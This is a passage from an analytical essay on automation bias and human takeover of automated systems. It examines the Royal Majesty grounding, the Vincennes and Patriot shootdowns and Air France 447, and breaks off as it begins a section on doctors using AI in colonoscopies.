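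The officers had good reasons to trust the GPS. It had worked well for about three years, it was more accurate than Loran-C, and its known failures were usually obvious. When something blocked the satellite signals, the map jumped about and the autopilot's loud alarm generally sounded, but neither happened on this voyage. The NTSB suggests that officers had come to rely on the alarm, which was meant only to back up the letters on the receiver.

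This record gave the crew good reason to believe that GPS was usually right, but much less reason to believe that it would always warn them when it was wrong. If the receiver had ever failed silently for a few hours and recovered, they might never have known.

An hourly comparison would also have taken little effort, because both receivers were at the chart table where the officers made their plots. At a minute each, three years of hourly comparisons, about 26,000 in all, would have taken less than 440 hours. That is little time to spend to avoid a $7 million accident and the danger to everyone on board. By the strict definition, then, the crew were complacent, although they did not know how often the receiver failed and nobody had taught them how the system could fail.

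The second officer's behavior in the last two hours before the grounding is better described as automation bias than complacency, because he had evidence that something was wrong and relied on the map instead. His trust in the map was no longer reasonable by the time he failed to find the BB buoy, because he had seen the buoys both by eye and on radar on earlier voyages.

### The board's recommendations

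The NTSB issued 28 new recommendations. It wanted Majesty Cruise Line to give officers formal training and to make them use landmarks, depth readings and more than one source of position. It asked Raytheon for alarms that continue until someone silences them, and STN Atlas for systems that compare independent receivers and alert the crew when the position source or its accuracy changes.

The NTSB also asked the US Coast Guard to propose international standards along these lines. Designers would have to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, a study of how each part could fail and what would follow. The NTSB thought such an analysis would probably have revealed the *Royal Majesty*'s problem.

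Comparing receivers seems the most valuable of these measures, because it restores an independent check without relying on an officer to remember to make it. Louder alarms help only if someone acts on them. A course change set off alarms on the bridge of the US Navy supply ship *Big Horn* before it ran aground in 2024, but investigators found no sign that anyone acknowledged them, according to Baird Maritime's *Probe reveals US Navy oiler ran aground in Arabian Sea*.

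### Jamming and spoofing

Many ships now face deliberate jamming, which drowns out satellite signals, or spoofing, which supplies false ones. Comparing two GPS receivers would have revealed a loose cable on one of them, but a spoofer can send false signals to both, so the second receiver is not an independent check against spoofing.

*Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships around the Gulf on February 28, 2026. Some appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, the director of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation attributes two groundings and a collision in 2025 to satellite interference. The low number of accidents relative to the amount of interference does not show that crews were cross-checking well, because false positions like these are easy to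 notice and some tankers responded by turning back.

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* says that her displayed position seemed to jump hundreds of miles and that the crew became disoriented. The error was noticeable, so the crew's difficulty may have been re-establishing their position without GPS. The same article warns that crews often lack training and procedures for attacks on GPS.

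A ferry accident is closer to the *Royal Majesty* case. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes a ship whose GPS receiver failed around a change of watch, while the electronic chart and one radar continued by dead reckoning. The accident happened even though this time several alarms were sounding and the officer going off watch knew that the receiver had lost its position, as Infomarine's *Lessons learned never rely on a single navigation appliance* also reports.

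The best evidence of good practice comes from *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026), which describes seven ships that reported GPS failures near Long Beach on the night of January 29, 2026. All the affected ships reached port safely. But visibility was good, the worst jumps lasted only minutes, and one ship's displayed speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, an obvious error.

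None of this shows that bridge crews now cross-check better than they did in 1995. The recent cases mostly involve errors that were easy to see, and nobody measured how often the crews compared GPS with an independent source. A fairer test would shift a ship's displayed position by half a mile every hour in a simulator and record how long officers took to notice.

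## Aegis and Patriot: similar automation in two military organizations

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted a wrong position, whereas the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, seven years earlier, had correct data in their computers but reported something else. On July 3, 1988, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track aircraft and guide missiles, recorded the airliner climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it, but people in the combat information center told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

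In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which had much the same kinds of automation as Aegis, shot down two allied aircraft. In both cases the system misclassified the aircraft and the crew did not correct the error.

### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with Aegis's taped record of each aircraft's track.

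The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late. One of its two guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners.

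The crew's first error was misidentifying the aircraft. An aircraft's transponder replies to a radar signal with a code. Airliners reply in Mode III, while the Navy associated a particular Mode II code with Iranian F-14s. About three minutes into the flight, an operator reported reading the F-14 code. He was using a separate unit that picked up replies from a distance he had to set by hand. He had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas, so after the airliner had flown on, he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Aegis recorded only a Mode III code for the airliner. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large shared screen, where others could take the label as confirmation.

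The altitude reports went wrong later. This table compares the recorded altitudes with what crew members remembered.

| Distance from the ship, nautical miles | Recorded altitude, feet | Altitudes that crew members recalled, feet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling; 7,800 |

The early recollections are too high and most of the later ones too low. Someone who really believed the aircraft was at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away would have interpreted a correct reading of 11,000 feet at 15 miles as a descent. This could explain how the idea of a descent began, but not why several people remembered 7,800 feet.

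The large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude. A person had to select the track on a console and read the altitude from a small display. He also had to remember the previous reading to know whether the aircraft was climbing.

The tactical information coordinator, a junior member of the team, called out falling altitudes whenever he found a gap on the crowded command circuit, and by the end he was yelling. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had a display in front of him that would have shown the altitude rising. He passed the reports on without looking at it, and testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Captain Will Rogers was directing the fight with the gunboats. He did not normally read his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it.

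One man did understand the situation correctly. He saw that the aircraft was slowly rising, jumped up and told the captain and the air adviser that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the warnings to the supposed F-14 continued.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first learned of a possible threat, and 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Senior officers disagreed about how much that report mattered. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. Knowing that the aircraft was climbing would not have proved it harmless, but might have given Rogers a reason to question the identification. Fogarty concluded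 that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

### Why did the crew report a descent?

Fogarty's explanation was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Nancy Roberts, 1992) reports that this did not satisfy everyone, because five people at five consoles remembered a descent. By Rogers's account, a medical team that visited the ship found it highly implausible that all five had misread the data in the same way.

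The five may not have read their displays independently. They could hear one another's reports, and Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the others had reached the coordinator's conclusion on their own. Their agreement may therefore have been weak evidence. The inquiry also collected their memories after they had had time to talk.

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, found support for an explanation Rogers preferred. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 during the flight. According to Roberts, Dotterway believed that the system had confused the airliner's number with that of a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft descending elsewhere. Operators who used the wrong number would have read the A-6's altitude.

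The Department of Defense timeline gives this theory some support. After the change, number 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered the approaching aircraft at 445 or 450 knots, although the airliner never went much above 385. But the same small display showed an aircraft's distance, so anyone reading the wrong track should have seen how far away it was. The published timeline, from which officials deleted many entries, shows only one operator selecting that track after the change, for five seconds.

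If Dotterway is right, the design of Aegis contributed more to the error than the Navy admitted. On either explanation, the airliner's own track showed a climb throughout. The air adviser trusted his colleagues and ignored this correct information, so automation bias describes the error poorly.

The crew's mistakes about the aircraft also misled people far from the ship. The crew reported to headquarters that they had shot down a descending F-14. In the Pentagon's first public account, Crowe described the aircraft as diving and outside the usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

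### Rochlin's criticism of Aegis

The Navy emphasized that Aegis had worked as designed. Gene Rochlin of the Berkeley group thought this was the most misleading statement of all. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990), he argued that the ship's people and machines formed one system, which had failed because it produced the wrong result.

Rochlin compared the *Vincennes* with the USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away with simpler equipment. The *Sides* tracked the same aircraft, and her captain judged it harmless and turned his attention elsewhere shortly before the *Vincennes* fired. Rochlin wrote that the two ships had faced precisely the same circumstances, but this is too strong, because the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not flying straight towards her. Communication aboard the *Sides* was also imperfect. Two of her crew recognized a civilian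 pilgrim flight and remembered telling the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

Rochlin's explanation uses the political scientist Martin Landau's distinction between control and management. People who exercise control trust a model to predict events and act to keep events on the planned course, while people who manage accept that they cannot remove the uncertainty and revise their ideas as they go. A football goalkeeper manages, because he has to keep adjusting to a play that nobody can predict exactly. Rochlin thought the officers of the *Sides* had been free to try out different explanations of what they saw, while the *Vincennes* crew had trained to activate an elaborate system against an expected threat.

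Rochlin also thought that Aegis had changed the officers' role in forming an overall picture of the situation. On the carriers he had studied, equipment fed information to a tactical action officer, who put it together. On the *Vincennes*, the computer-run missile system seemed to be at the center, and the captain mainly decided whether to let it fire. Rochlin found little sign in the inquiry that anyone on an Aegis cruiser was expected to "have the bubble".

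This is a plausible reading of the evidence, but the inquiry was meant to find culpable conduct, not to study who understood the overall situation. Some of what Rochlin saw may also have come from a staffing mistake that a captain could make on a ship without Aegis. Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer to the seat beside him as an adviser and left a less experienced man to coordinate the team. Crist thought this removed a double check on the reports.

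Rochlin developed the argument in his 1997 book *Trapped in the Net*, which also covers offices, financial markets, cockpits and power stations. Operators build the bubble by gathering readings from different places, noticing which ones disagree and deciding what would explain them all. A computer can do much of this and display the result, but the operators then get less practice at it and may not know how the computer did it. According to Publishers Weekly, the book's examples include nuclear plant operators who are less likely to sense that something is going wrong on the plant floor.

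Computers can also use up the time people need for this work. Salon's *Little crashes lead to big crashes* (1997) describes Rochlin's idea of "slack consumption", in which faster communication leads everyone to expect faster responses. An unanswered email rarely matters much, but Rochlin worried about the effect on air traffic controllers in a thunderstorm and warships in battle.

Crowe made nearly the opposite claim about Aegis. Its long-range radar detects aircraft earlier, so operators have more time to gather information and think. He accepted that much of this advantage disappears close to an airfield, where the *Vincennes* was. Both men could be right, because a navy that buys a radar for the extra warning may then send the ship to places where there is less warning, or give the crew more to do in the time they have. The computers also allowed the crew to follow far more aircraft than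 they could have plotted by hand, so without them the crew would have known much less about the aircraft around them.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the shootdowns to show how an organization can encourage its staff to rely on automation.

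In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks targets, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet set conditions unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved an attack on a track the system had misidentified. That person had the authority to refuse but did not have a good enough picture of the situation to justify refusing.

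A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the loss of the F/A-18 in *Army of None* (2018). A headquarters saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The officers at the headquarters meant only to prepare for an attack and had lost track of how the battery would respond to the order. It was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

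In both cases the system classified an aircraft as a missile, which made the error harder to catch. A crew that believes a missile is coming also believes it has almost no time to check, so the wrong classification discouraged the check that could have corrected it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found human and technical failures and criticized the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. Training emphasized rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

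### Comparing the Navy with the Army

Like Patriot, Aegis can fire without human approval, so the technology alone does not explain why people used the two systems differently. This comparison comes mainly from Kahn and colleagues.

| | Aegis in the Navy | Patriot in the Army around 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Three sets of rules, which the crew can switch on separately or together | One automatic identification mode |
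| Automatic firing | Available for threats that meet set conditions | Available, and the default in the 2002 guidance |
| People checking a track | Several qualified officers and sailors, who can identify it by hand even when the automation is on | An operator who might approve the system's identification |
| Training | Continuous, with responsibility placed on the crew | Rote drills, according to critics |

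Aegis crews call the automation's settings "doctrine", according to Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training center. Officers choose and test the settings for the ship's mission, and the captain approves them, so the automation carries out decisions that people on board have already thought through. Scharre contrasts this with Patriot crews who trusted a system they did not understand well enough.

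This seems the most valuable difference between the two services. An officer who sets the system to treat certain speeds and altitudes as hostile has to consider which harmless aircraft might also fit, so he learns something about how the rules could go wrong before they do. He still needs current reports to know what a particular aircraft is doing at a particular moment.

The evidence for the Navy's approach is weaker than it appears in the table. Kahn and colleagues describe a "bias towards the human", but they rely partly on a 1991 training manual. It warns that identification equipment may fail, but also tells crews that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, they must assume the contact is an enemy. Crews who distrust the equipment can therefore still be too ready to believe in a threat. The crew of the *Vincennes* reasoned in a similar way when they counted the airliner's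 failure to answer warnings against it.

The report is also wrong that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian. The system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a Mode III code. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another. Aegis left that judgement to people. The crew therefore failed to use correct data that should have made them doubt their own identification, rather than overruling a correct identification by the computer.

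The accident record also cannot show which service is safer. The *Vincennes* disaster happened under the Navy's more human-centered approach. In December 2024, a month after the Georgetown report came out, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members survived. A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked, what threat its crew faced, and how often the crew correctly held fire. Many allied aircraft were flying near Patriot crews in 2003, so the crews had many chances to shoot one down by mistake in a few weeks.

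The two services also had different amounts of time. Flight 655 took about seven minutes to come from 47 nautical miles away to within 10. A ballistic missile travelling at, for example, 1.5 kilometres a second would cover the same distance in about 46 seconds. An Army crew facing that missile would not have time for several people to examine the track, as the Navy did, and could reasonably let the machine fire. The Army's mistake was to apply the same habits when the target might be an aircraft. A separate rule for doubtful tracks, under which the system would not fire by default, would have kept the fast response where the Army needed it. It would also have exposed the battery to more risk from a real missile that the system had not clearly identified, and somebody would have had to decide how much risk to accept.

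### Displays built after the *Vincennes*

Crowe recommended changing the Aegis displays rather than giving captains less computing. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, he proposed that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted the system to separate crucial information from the rest, so that the captain and his assistants would not have to keep looking from one display to another.

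The Navy then paid for a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which studied how teams make such decisions and built a prototype display to support them. The display plotted an aircraft's recent altitude and speed, so an officer could see a climb as a rising line without remembering earlier numbers. It also listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing, and the assumptions each required. With this display, an officer on the *Vincennes* who believed the aircraft was an F-14 would have seen the civilian code and the climb listed as evidence against that explanation.

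Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight teams of experienced naval officers in simulated encounters (*Implications of Decision-Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, 1998). With the new display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early. They also needed fewer messages to clarify the situation and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

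These results count against any general claim that computers weaken an operator's picture of the situation. The prototype stored the evidence, which people remember badly under pressure, and left them to interpret it. Interpretation is roughly the work that Rochlin feared computers would take away. But eight teams is a small sample, and more defensive actions don't necessarily mean fewer airliners shot down. The drop in messages is also a mixed result, because carrier crews catch mistakes partly by talking. If officers stop asking one another questions because they can all see the same display, they may not notice when the display is wrong.

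## Air France 447: taking over when the autopilot disconnects

Early on June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had disconnected four minutes and 23 seconds before it hit the water. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, reconstructs those minutes from the flight recorders, which search teams raised from the seabed 23 months after the accident.

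On the *Royal Majesty*, the autopilot steered by a false position for 33 hours and no alarm sounded. The A330's computers detected almost immediately that their speed readings were inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected with a loud warning. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this failure came close to that. The crew knew they had to fly the aircraft themselves, but they did not know why.

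### Three probes and a change of mode

An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, so a single faulty probe will disagree with the other two. That night, ice crystals probably blocked all three within a few seconds of one another, so their readings were no longer independent.

A pilot flies the A330 with a sidestick, and computers translate its movements into movements of the control surfaces using a set of rules called a flight-control law. In normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air) is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

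When the computers rejected the speed readings, they switched to a mode called alternate 2B, which has no protection against a stall. Pulling the stick back had much the same effect as before, but moving it sideways now controlled the wing surfaces directly, so the pilot had to correct every roll himself.

The captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The copilot in the left seat, who was monitoring him, had 4,479. Both were alert and attentive. They had just turned 12 degrees to avoid bad weather, and the pilot flying had warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence.

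### The first 46 seconds

As the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m., a gust rolled the aircraft about eight degrees to the right. The blocked probes made the speed on the left display drop from about 275 knots to 60 and the displayed altitude fall by about 300 feet. The pilot flying said "I have the controls", moved the stick sharply from side to side and pulled it back.

He may have been trying to regain the height he seemed to have lost. The BEA also suggests that he was acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or that the rolling took up all his attention. A simulation showed that if he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but stayed at nearly the same height.

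The stall warning sounded twice within ten seconds, each time for a second or less. The monitoring pilot asked "What is that?" and soon after said "we've lost the speeds". He then read from the screen that lists faults and the actions to take. It showed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of the automatic throttle, but not that the speed readings disagreed. The screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, in which the crew holds a set pitch and thrust until the readings can be trusted again.

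Meanwhile the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. At its cruising speed of about 240 metres a second, an aircraft that climbs 3,000 feet (914 metres) with just enough thrust to balance the drag slows to

√(240² − 2 × 9.8 × 914) ≈ 199 metres a second,

a loss of about a sixth. Flight 447 lost more than that, partly because its engines were at first producing too little thrust even for level flight.

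The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot probably took this to mean that his colleague would correct the flight path, and he went back to looking for the fault. It was dark, they were in cloud, and neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick.

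### The stall and the captain's return

Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft was at about 37,500 feet and still climbing. The left speed display had been working again for 15 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft began to shake, reached about 38,000 feet and then started to fall, but neither pilot mentioned a stall.

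The pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. On an A330 this kind of shaking occurs only near a stall, but the copilots' theoretical training had also associated it with excessive speed. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which would have been reasonable in normal law.

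The flight director may have misled him too. It consists of two bars on each pilot's display that show where to point the nose. The bars disappeared with the speed readings and came back several times in a different mode, with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. No one called out the change. When the stall warning began, the bars indicated that he should raise the nose slightly.

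The captain returned to the cockpit 97 seconds after the disconnection. The altimeter showed about 35,000 feet, about the same as when he had left. The nose was up and the engines were near full power, yet the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. Within seconds of his return, the stall warning stopped.

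The stall warning stopped because the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, and the warning can't sound without a valid angle. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. The crew could have thought that lowering the nose caused the problem and pulling back solved it.

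The BEA thought that by about 2:12 only a very determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered. The recordings end at 2:14:28, with the nose 16 degrees up and the aircraft still falling at nearly 11,000 feet a minute.

### Why takeover is hardest when automation fails

A pilot taking over from a failed autopilot has to re-establish what the aircraft is doing, work out which functions the computers are still performing, and fly by hand, all at the same time. Each task makes the others harder. On Air France 447, the monitoring pilot could not diagnose the failure properly while the flight path was changing, and the pilot flying could not judge how to handle the aircraft without knowing what mode it was in.

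An autopilot flies for hours in easy conditions and tends to disconnect when something unusual has happened, so the pilot takes over when the aircraft is harder than usual to fly. Bainbridge's manual operators might spend a quarter of an hour or more getting a feel for a process before they took it over. The crew of Flight 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, and they were surprised for the first few, which the BEA considered a normal reaction for any crew.

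Airlines and manufacturers had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and choose the right procedure. The BEA concluded that a severe enough surprise can prevent both steps. As with the blocked probes, two defences that looked separate depended on the same thing, here the crew's ability to think clearly.

Like the driver whose navigation device fails, these pilots were out of the loop when the autopilot disconnected. They had been paying attention to the weather, the temperature and the route while the autopilot handled the aircraft, so they understood the conditions around it but had a poor sense of how close it was to a stall.

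### What airline pilots retain

Long-haul pilots get little practice at flying by hand. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had spent 368 hours in the air and made 16 landings, or about one for every 23 hours.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested what such pilots can still do. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers removed the automation in stages. They first switched off the autopilot, so pilots had to follow the flight director's instructions by hand, and then switched off the flight director, so pilots had to fly without any of these aids.

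The pilots still controlled the aircraft and scanned the instruments mostly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to build a picture, rely on it and update it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

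This supports Rochlin's worry that computers take over the work through which people form a picture of what is happening. But the study tested pilots only once, so it cannot show how much of their weakness came from automation. Its results are also consistent with the poor handling on Flight 447, because the 747 pilots had learned to fly arrivals by hand and kept the skill, while the Air France copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Deskilling includes never learning a skill, and that seems to describe the copilots better than losing a skill does.

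In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) report a related experiment on what pilots think about while the automation is flying. Eighteen experienced pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a 747-400 simulator, using as much automation as they liked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers periodically interrupted them to ask whether they were thinking about the immediate task, planning ahead or thinking about something unrelated.

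The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?* reports that pilots thought more about the "big picture" at a higher level of automation. The higher level did not by itself make their minds wander, but their thoughts were more likely to drift when the flight was going smoothly and the automation required no input from them. Automation therefore gave pilots time to think about the flight, but they used only some of it that way.

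In another study by the same two researchers, pilots had to monitor a flight for particular events. UC Santa Barbara reports that they admitted to unrelated thoughts up to half the time and missed a quarter of the events. Interruptions such as radio calls kept them alert but also made them miss things. Keeping pilots busier would solve this problem only if the extra work made them follow the flight. Casner suggested giving pilots a larger part in the flight when everything is going well.

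### Sensors, warnings or training?

The blocked probes started the sequence, and the aviation industry already knew about the problem. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace that probe model and modified the first aircraft two days before the accident. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had confirmed that the failure was serious but had not required the replacement.

The sensor fault alone cannot explain the crash. The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and every crew kept control. On Flight 447, all three speed displays were working and consistent about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The crew had usable speeds as the stall developed, although they had little reason to trust them.

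The stall warnings explain the later part of the accident better than the beginning. The captain had poor evidence of what was happening because the warning had just stopped when he returned to the cockpit, and the pilot at the controls had worse evidence because it restarted whenever he lowered the nose. But the first nose-up inputs came before any stall warning, and the crew did not respond correctly to the continuous warning, which sounded for nearly a minute.

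Earlier crews had also doubted this warning. It sounded in nine of the thirteen cases, and many of the pilots investigators interviewed thought it was inconsistent with their situation. In moderate turbulence at cruising altitude, it can sound briefly when the aircraft is in no real danger, so pilots who had heard it this way before might have learned to discount it.

Training seems to explain the most. Four of the thirteen crews did not recognize that their airspeeds were unreliable, and none applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, so the fault probably lies in the procedure or in how airlines teach it. The Air France copilots had practised the procedure a few months earlier, but at low altitude and without the long list of fault messages they saw that night. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, knowing that a stall was coming.

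In 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up, much as the Air France crew later did, and one pulled the stick back as far as it would go. Unlike the Air France crew, they acted on the stall warning, pushing the nose down hard each of the several times it sounded. Their height varied by less than 600 feet.

A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove those mistakes had caused the crash. On May 21, 2026, an appeals court convicted both and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026). Airbus said it would appeal.

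The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", as The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. This fits the BEA's evidence that other crews had met the same failure and misunderstood it. The court also held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is harder to accept as an account of the causes, because the pilots' inputs caused the stall, even if better training would probably have prevented those inputs.

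### The safety record of automated airliners

Flight 447 is famous partly because such accidents are rare. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one for every 5.8 million. In the early 1970s, when airliners had much less automation, the rate was more than ten times higher. The improvement came partly from better engines, weather radar and terrain warnings, and partly from automation, including the protections that prevent stalls in normal law. It would make little sense to remove these systems so that pilots could practise without them.

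A good record can still hide a weakness. The BEA found that Air France, Airbus and the authorities had considered the risk of lost airspeed under control, since a procedure existed and no crew had strayed far from its flight path. Thirteen safe outcomes are weaker evidence than they appear. If one crew in five would have lost control, the chance of thirteen crews in a row keeping it would be

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055,

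or about one in eighteen. The true risk was probably much lower than one in five, but the outcomes alone could not show that. The crews' failure to use the procedure was an earlier sign of trouble, and an organization preoccupied with failure would have asked why it kept happening.

### Manual flying and upset training since 2009

The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practice flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude, and that simulator sessions include surprises. Pilots rarely, if ever, fly by hand in cruise, so they have to learn most of this in a simulator.

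In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave airlines until 2019 to train pilots to recover from full stalls and upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally reaches an extreme attitude or speed. Pilots must also practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed. The FAA was responding mainly to another 2009 stall accident, the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo. In Europe, EASA requires upset training for airline crews, and since December 2019 new airline pilots have also had to do at least three hours of it in a real aircraft.

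These rules directly address the gap in the copilots' training. They do less to prepare pilots for surprise, because pilots in a simulator expect trouble. An instructor can vary the failure and its timing, but cannot easily recreate the many quiet hours that can come before a failure on a long night flight.

Regulators have also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. Casner's results suggest this is useful but not sufficient. A pilot who switches off the autopilot and follows the flight director practises the skill pilots retain best. To practise the weaker skills, she would have to switch off the flight director too, or keep track of her position without the map and then check it against the map.

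### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Some manufacturers and airlines have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot stays at the controls during cruise while the other rests. A long flight that now carries three pilots could then carry two. EASA commissioned research on the idea and published the results in 2025. The researchers could not show that, in today's cockpits, one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two. Their concerns included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a colleague who has just woken up.

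Flight 447 suggests how little time a resting pilot might have to return and help. The captain arrived 52 seconds after the monitoring pilot first called him. The aircraft had gone from steady cruise to the continuous stall warning in only 46 seconds. Even if a lone pilot had called for help as soon as the autopilot disconnected, a colleague who took 52 seconds to arrive would have come in after that warning began.

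The second pilot on Flight 447 noticed the climb, and the BEA judged his instructions to descend imprecise but sufficient for the short term, had his colleague followed them fully. Supporters of single-pilot cockpits could still point out that two pilots were at the controls and lost the aircraft. A cockpit designed for one pilot might handle an airspeed failure automatically, so that the pilot would not have to take over. Its designers would then need to show that it could also handle failures they had not anticipated, because the pilot would face those alone after having even less to do beforehand.

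## Doctors and programmers who work with AI assistance

Casner tested Boeing 747 pilots only once, so the test could not measure how much skill they had lost to automation. That requires comparing people's unaided work before and after they start using automation. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published such a comparison of Polish doctors who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

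In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for small growths called polyps while slowly withdrawing the camera. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Computer-aided detection analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp.

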